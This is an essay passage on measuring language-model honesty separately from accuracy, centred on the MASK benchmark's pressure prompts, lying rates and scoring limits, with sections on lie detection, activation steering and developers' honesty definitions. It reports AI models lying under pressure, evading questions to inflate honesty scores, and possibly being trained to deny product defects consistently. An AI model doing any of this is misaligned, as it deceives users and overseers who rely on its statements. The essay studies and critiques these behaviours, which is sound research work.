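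By contrast, a model may have learned a myth from its training data. If it says that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, repeats this however someone asks, and relies on it when planning an aquarium, its answer is an honest mistake, provided that the model has beliefs. A model that is 60% sure that Canberra is Australia's capital falls between these two cases. Its answer "Probably Canberra" would be sincere even if the capital were another city. If it just says "Canberra", it gives its honest best guess but overstates its confidence, even though the answer is correct.

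Consistency is therefore only weak evidence of an honest mistake. A model that developers have rewarded for giving its best guess may repeat the same wrong answer a hundred times with little confidence in it. Raising the stated penalty for wrong answers might show that it was guessing, but only if the model has learned to take penalties into account.

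## Measuring honesty apart from correctness in language models

A quiz can show that a model's answers are wrong, but not whether the model believed them. Suppose three models take a quiz of 100 questions. Model A believes the right answer to 60 of them, while models B and C believe the right answer to 90. A and B always output what they believe, so they score 60 and 90. C gives false answers to 30 of the questions it believes the right answer to, so it also scores 60. B is better informed than A but no more honest, and A and C get the same score even though only A is honest.

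The best-known quiz of this kind is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, are ones that people often get wrong because of a popular myth. The best model at the time gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned more of the myths. According to *The MASK Benchmark*, even larger models have since reversed this trend. Neither trend is much evidence about honesty, since a model that repeats a myth it has learned may be sincere.

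### How MASK works

Richard Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to measure honesty and accuracy separately. It has 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are public. The researchers keep the other 500 private to check whether a model does well only on items its developers could have seen. Each item concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

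1. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions. They treat a consistent set of answers as the model's belief, and otherwise record that it has none.
2. In a separate conversation, they use a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model some reason to state a falsehood.
3. Another language model reads the answers and records which version of the proposition each one commits to, if any. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment, but "all scientific evidence indicates" does.
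4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts, to measure accuracy.

Suppose the pressure prompt makes the model a speechwriter for a politician who claims that hardly any Americans are poor. If the model has a belief about this claim and takes a position on it in the speech, there are four possible outcomes.

| Neutral answer | What the speech claims | Honest? | Accurate? | Result |
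|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | yes | yes | an honest, correct statement |
| above 5% | not above 5% | no | yes | a lie |
| not above 5% | not above 5% | yes | no | an honest mistake |
| not above 5% | above 5% | no | no | a lie that happens to be true |

The second model counts as accurate despite saying something false, because accuracy here concerns what it believes. MASK follows the subjectivist definition of a lie, so the fourth model counts as lying even though what it says is true. The fourth case should be rare, since the politician wants the false claim.

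The third model counts as honest, but it had no incentive to lie, because it already believed what the politician wanted to hear. A model with many false beliefs will often be in this position, and may get a better honesty score than it would if its beliefs were accurate.

The real items have the same structure. *MASK*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, includes an item about a man who submitted fraudulent requests for absentee ballots. One neutral question asks whether he did it, yes or no. A second asks for the model's thoughts on the case, and a third suggests that the accusations are just political attacks. The pressure prompt makes the model the man's communications officer, whose job is to protect his reputation. In other items, the model has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, supply false statistics, or defend a false statement it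 has already made.

### Larger models know more but lie as much

Ren and colleagues highlight ten leading models of early 2025, whose lying rates range from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Most of these models were accurate on more than 70% of items. Ignorance therefore can't explain most of their false statements, and the benchmark's definition of a lie excludes falsehoods that result from ignorance.

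The researchers then compared 27 models by training computation. They used rank correlation, which is 100% if two orderings are the same, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with computation was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. If honesty were just a result of knowing more, both correlations should have been positive.

But the negative figure doesn't show that larger models are less honest. Small models often have no consistent belief about a proposition, and without one they can't lie about it. When the researchers excluded these cases, the correlation was still negative but weaker. They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. With the same exclusions, this measure had no correlation with computation. Neither figure corrects for models that already believed the falsehood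 and so had no reason to lie. It seems safe to conclude only that larger models were not more honest.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how often models lie in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only items that had produced a dishonest answer when the prompt writers tested them on several existing models. The automatic judging adds some error, since it matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore be only judging error, but the gap between 26.6% and 63.0% is far too large to dismiss.

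### Evasions and missing beliefs

MASK's honesty score is the percentage of items on which a model does not lie. Evasive answers and items on which the model has no belief therefore raise the score as much as honest answers do. Scale Labs acknowledges on *MASK*, its public leaderboard for the 500 private items, that the score is higher for models whose beliefs are unclear.

The effect is large for some models. The first four columns of figures below are taken or calculated from *The MASK Benchmark*. The last column gives the share of answers that were honest, counting only honest answers and lies.

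| Model | Lies | Honest answers | Neither | Accuracy | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lying rate in the paper and therefore the best honesty score. But when it had a belief and gave a definite answer, it contradicted the belief about half the time, probably because it was just answering erratically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same lying rate, although Claude gave an honest answer more than twice as often.

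Ren and colleagues have good reason to exclude evasions from the lying rate. A press officer who says "no comment" has not lied, and a model that always refused to answer should have a lying rate of zero. They record evasions separately and say that they set out to measure false statements, not the withholding of true ones. But calling the result an honesty score is a problem, because a person can also deceive by being evasive. A reader who wants to know whether a model will tell the truth should look at its honest answers as well as its lies.

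### Whether neutral answers reveal beliefs

The method depends on Ren and colleagues' definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives when under no pressure to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They take no position on whether models believe things as people do. In support of the definition, they report that larger models pass these consistency checks more often, which suggests that the answers depend on something stable.

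But MASK can detect a lie only if the model tells the truth when the question is neutral. If the spiteful clerk told every traveller "platform 7", whether or not anyone pressured her, she would pass the test because her neutral answer would match the others. Likewise, if a company trained a model to deny a product's defects in every conversation, the training might have changed the model's belief, or it might have taught the model to lie consistently. MASK would classify the model as honest in both cases.

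A model that answers neutral prompts consistently may only be repeating its best guess. If it then gives a different answer under pressure, it is doubtful whether it disbelieved that answer.

Conversely, a pressure prompt might change what the model believes. A clerk who says "platform 7" because a colleague has just persuaded her that the train has moved is not lying, even if she would have said "platform 4" a minute earlier. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim new evidence or present a well-researched argument. That removes the obvious cases, but a confident draft full of falsehoods might still persuade a model.

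In about 27% of items, the researchers don't ask the model what it believes. They privately give it facts, such as information about its employer's product, and assume it believes them. The experiments with implanted facts give some reason for caution, since models readily abandoned false facts that had appeared only in their instructions. But those facts contradicted what the models had already learned. The assumption is more reasonable in these items because the model has no other information about an invented company.

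### Whether playing a part is lying

*The MASK Benchmark* defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. An actor who says "I killed the king" isn't lying under this definition, and perhaps a model that writes a politician's speech on request isn't either. The test checks only whether the statement differs from the belief. The researchers say that the intent to mislead is built into the items, which exclude obvious role-play and fiction and involve texts that could deceive someone, such as grant proposals and press statements.

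That is a good answer to the comparison with actors, because a theatre audience knows it is watching a play and the readers of a press statement expect facts. It is less convincing about who is lying. If the politician knows the poverty figure and asks for a speech that denies it, the model hasn't deceived him. He will deceive the public when he gives the speech, and the model will have helped, as a human speechwriter might. The case is different if a company's chatbot tells a customer that a product has no known defects, though the chatbot's instructions list several. The chatbot is addressing the customer directly, and he doesn't know it is playing a part. MASK includes both kinds of case, and its overall score doesn't distinguish them.

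Ren and colleagues also tested whether models would admit to lying. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they tried to take it out of its role and asked about the answer again. In the cases the benchmark had labeled clearly honest or dishonest, GPT-4o's reports matched the labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels identify statements the model would reject in other circumstances. It doesn't answer the objection about role-play, because an actor would also disown his character's false statements after the play.

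In a further experiment that bears more directly on motives, the researchers asked models to choose between many possible outcomes, including honest ones, such as returning a lost wallet with all the cash, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes tended to lie less on MASK (a correlation of about −52%). So the scores probably reflect something more general than a model's willingness to write speeches. Someone who thinks models only play parts could still say that developers trained some of them to play a more honest character.

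The dispute over the word "lying" matters less to a developer deciding whether to use a model. Customers can't rely on a chatbot that says one thing to a neutral questioner and the opposite when its instructions favour a falsehood.

### Changing honesty without adding knowledge

If honesty and accuracy are different, it should be possible to improve one without the other. The simplest way to try this is to tell a model to be honest. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to respond in a way that is "honest and truthful", which raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B. The instruction contained no facts, so the improvement can't have come from better information.

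Researchers can also intervene inside the network by pushing a model's activations towards patterns associated with honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods of doing this, which raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The paper describes this score as the share of honest answers, but Ren and colleagues found that the same model answered honestly only 24.7% of the time and avoided lying 55.1% of the time. The starting score of 53.6% is much closer to the 55.1% figure, so evasions probably count towards the score, and part of the improvement may come from the model evading more often.

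*Can LLMs Lie?*, a September 2025 paper by Haoran Huan and colleagues, examines a model's internal activations to separate lies from hallucinations. A model hallucinates when it gives a false answer while trying to answer correctly, and lies when it gives a false answer although it could have given the right one. Huan and colleagues looked for the parts of a network involved in lying and found that changing a model's activations could make it lie more or less. If such a change makes the model answer correctly, it must already have had the information. That is better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone, but the method works best when researchers have told the model to lie and so already know which answers are lies.

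Unprompted lies are harder to detect. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, the trained detectors barely outperformed models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat them. A detector may learn what lies look like in one kind of situation without learning to recognise when a statement conflicts with the speaker's beliefs.

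### Scores since the original study

Some later models do much better. On the leaderboard from Scale Labs, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering, and the highest score is 96.3%. Scale AI's *MASK*, an earlier version of the same page, already listed a high of 96.1% in September 2025, so there has been little room for improvement since. Other strong models score far lower, including an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55.9% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 56.9%. These gaps between models of roughly the same generation support Ren and colleagues' view that honesty depends mostly on how developers design and fine-tune a model.

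*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about one person's project, describes a similar division between accuracy and honesty. Across seven newer models, accuracy still rose with training computation. Most of these models were at least as dishonest as the old trend would predict, but two were much more honest and also among the most accurate. The post is a preview that gives no figures, and estimates of the computation used to train the latest commercial models are partly guesswork. Still, two clear exceptions would be enough to show that a model can be both knowledgeable and honest under pressure.

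A score near 96% still leaves open how the model avoids lying. It may give honest answers, or it may have learned to evade.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues proposed a standard in *Truthful AI* that can be applied without knowing what a model believes. They call a falsehood *negligent* if it was unacceptably likely to be false and AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise this. An assessor needs to know what the system said, what information it had or could easily have obtained, and what similar systems can do.

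Suppose the railway's chatbot gives the wrong platform because a controller has just moved the train. If it used the current timetable and had no way of learning about the change, its answer was false but not negligent. If it used last year's timetable when the current one was available, its answer was negligent, whether or not the chatbot has any beliefs. Similarly, honest belief is no defence in the law of negligent misstatement. MASK would classify both answers as honest but inaccurate.

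The standard also removes the advantage that MASK gives to models without beliefs. A small model that answers at random can't lie by MASK's definition if it has no consistent belief, but it can be negligent. The standard becomes stricter as technology improves, so a false answer that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent today.

A standard based on negligent falsehoods groups lies with careless errors. A system that recognises a statement as false and outputs it anyway is at least negligent, but so is one that never checked. The difference matters to developers because a better timetable would help a chatbot that gives wrong times through carelessness, whereas a deceptive chatbot could use it to mislead people more effectively. The standard also misses lies that turn out to be true, since they aren't falsehoods.

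Another objection is that assessors have no direct access to the truth. They can only compare a statement with what they find credible, so in practice they will enforce credibility. The examiners in Stokke's story would have marked "rats give birth to rats" as a negligent falsehood, and developers who wanted their systems to pass would have trained them to agree with the examiners.

This is a serious problem for disputed questions, and it would be worse if a government or company chose the assessors. It is less serious for questions about railway platforms, where anyone can check the answer. Assessors can also reduce it by judging how well the evidence supports a statement rather than whether they agree with it. A system that cited observations of rats giving birth, for example, would have good support for its statement. But assessors would still rely on their own view of what counts as good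 evidence. MASK avoids some of this difficulty because researchers don't need to know the truth to see that a statement contradicts a belief. They do need to know it to measure accuracy and to write prompts that favour a falsehood.

### How developers define honesty

Developers have not always separated honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues criticise Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude models for describing its honesty tests as tests of whether a model provides "accurate and factual information". By that description, a better-informed model would count as more honest.

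Under Anthropic's later constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should also have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning. The first requirement concerns sincerity, and the second is closer to care for accuracy. The honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a role at the user's request is not lying, although Claude may have other reasons to refuse. By this standard, some of the speeches and press statements that MASK counts as lies would not be dishonest, but a chatbot that hides a defect from the customer it is talking to would still be dishonest.

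OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is stricter than MASK about evasion. Under its 2025 versions, models should not, by default, mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. A model that dodged a customer's question about a dangerous defect could break this rule while improving its MASK score. The Spec covers factual errors and expressing uncertainty separately.

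xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which a model lies, meaning that it knowingly makes false statements "intended to be received as true". This is nearly the same as MASK's definition, and xAI uses MASK to measure it. The company also reports that training its model to be honest reduced deception. The numbers need some care, though. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a correction to its MASK result five days after the card first appeared.

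A developer also has to decide what to do about a bad score. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty and then released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9%. The company said that the model was meant for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That may make political disinformation less of a concern, but programmers still rely on a coding model to tell them whether it ran the tests and the program passed.
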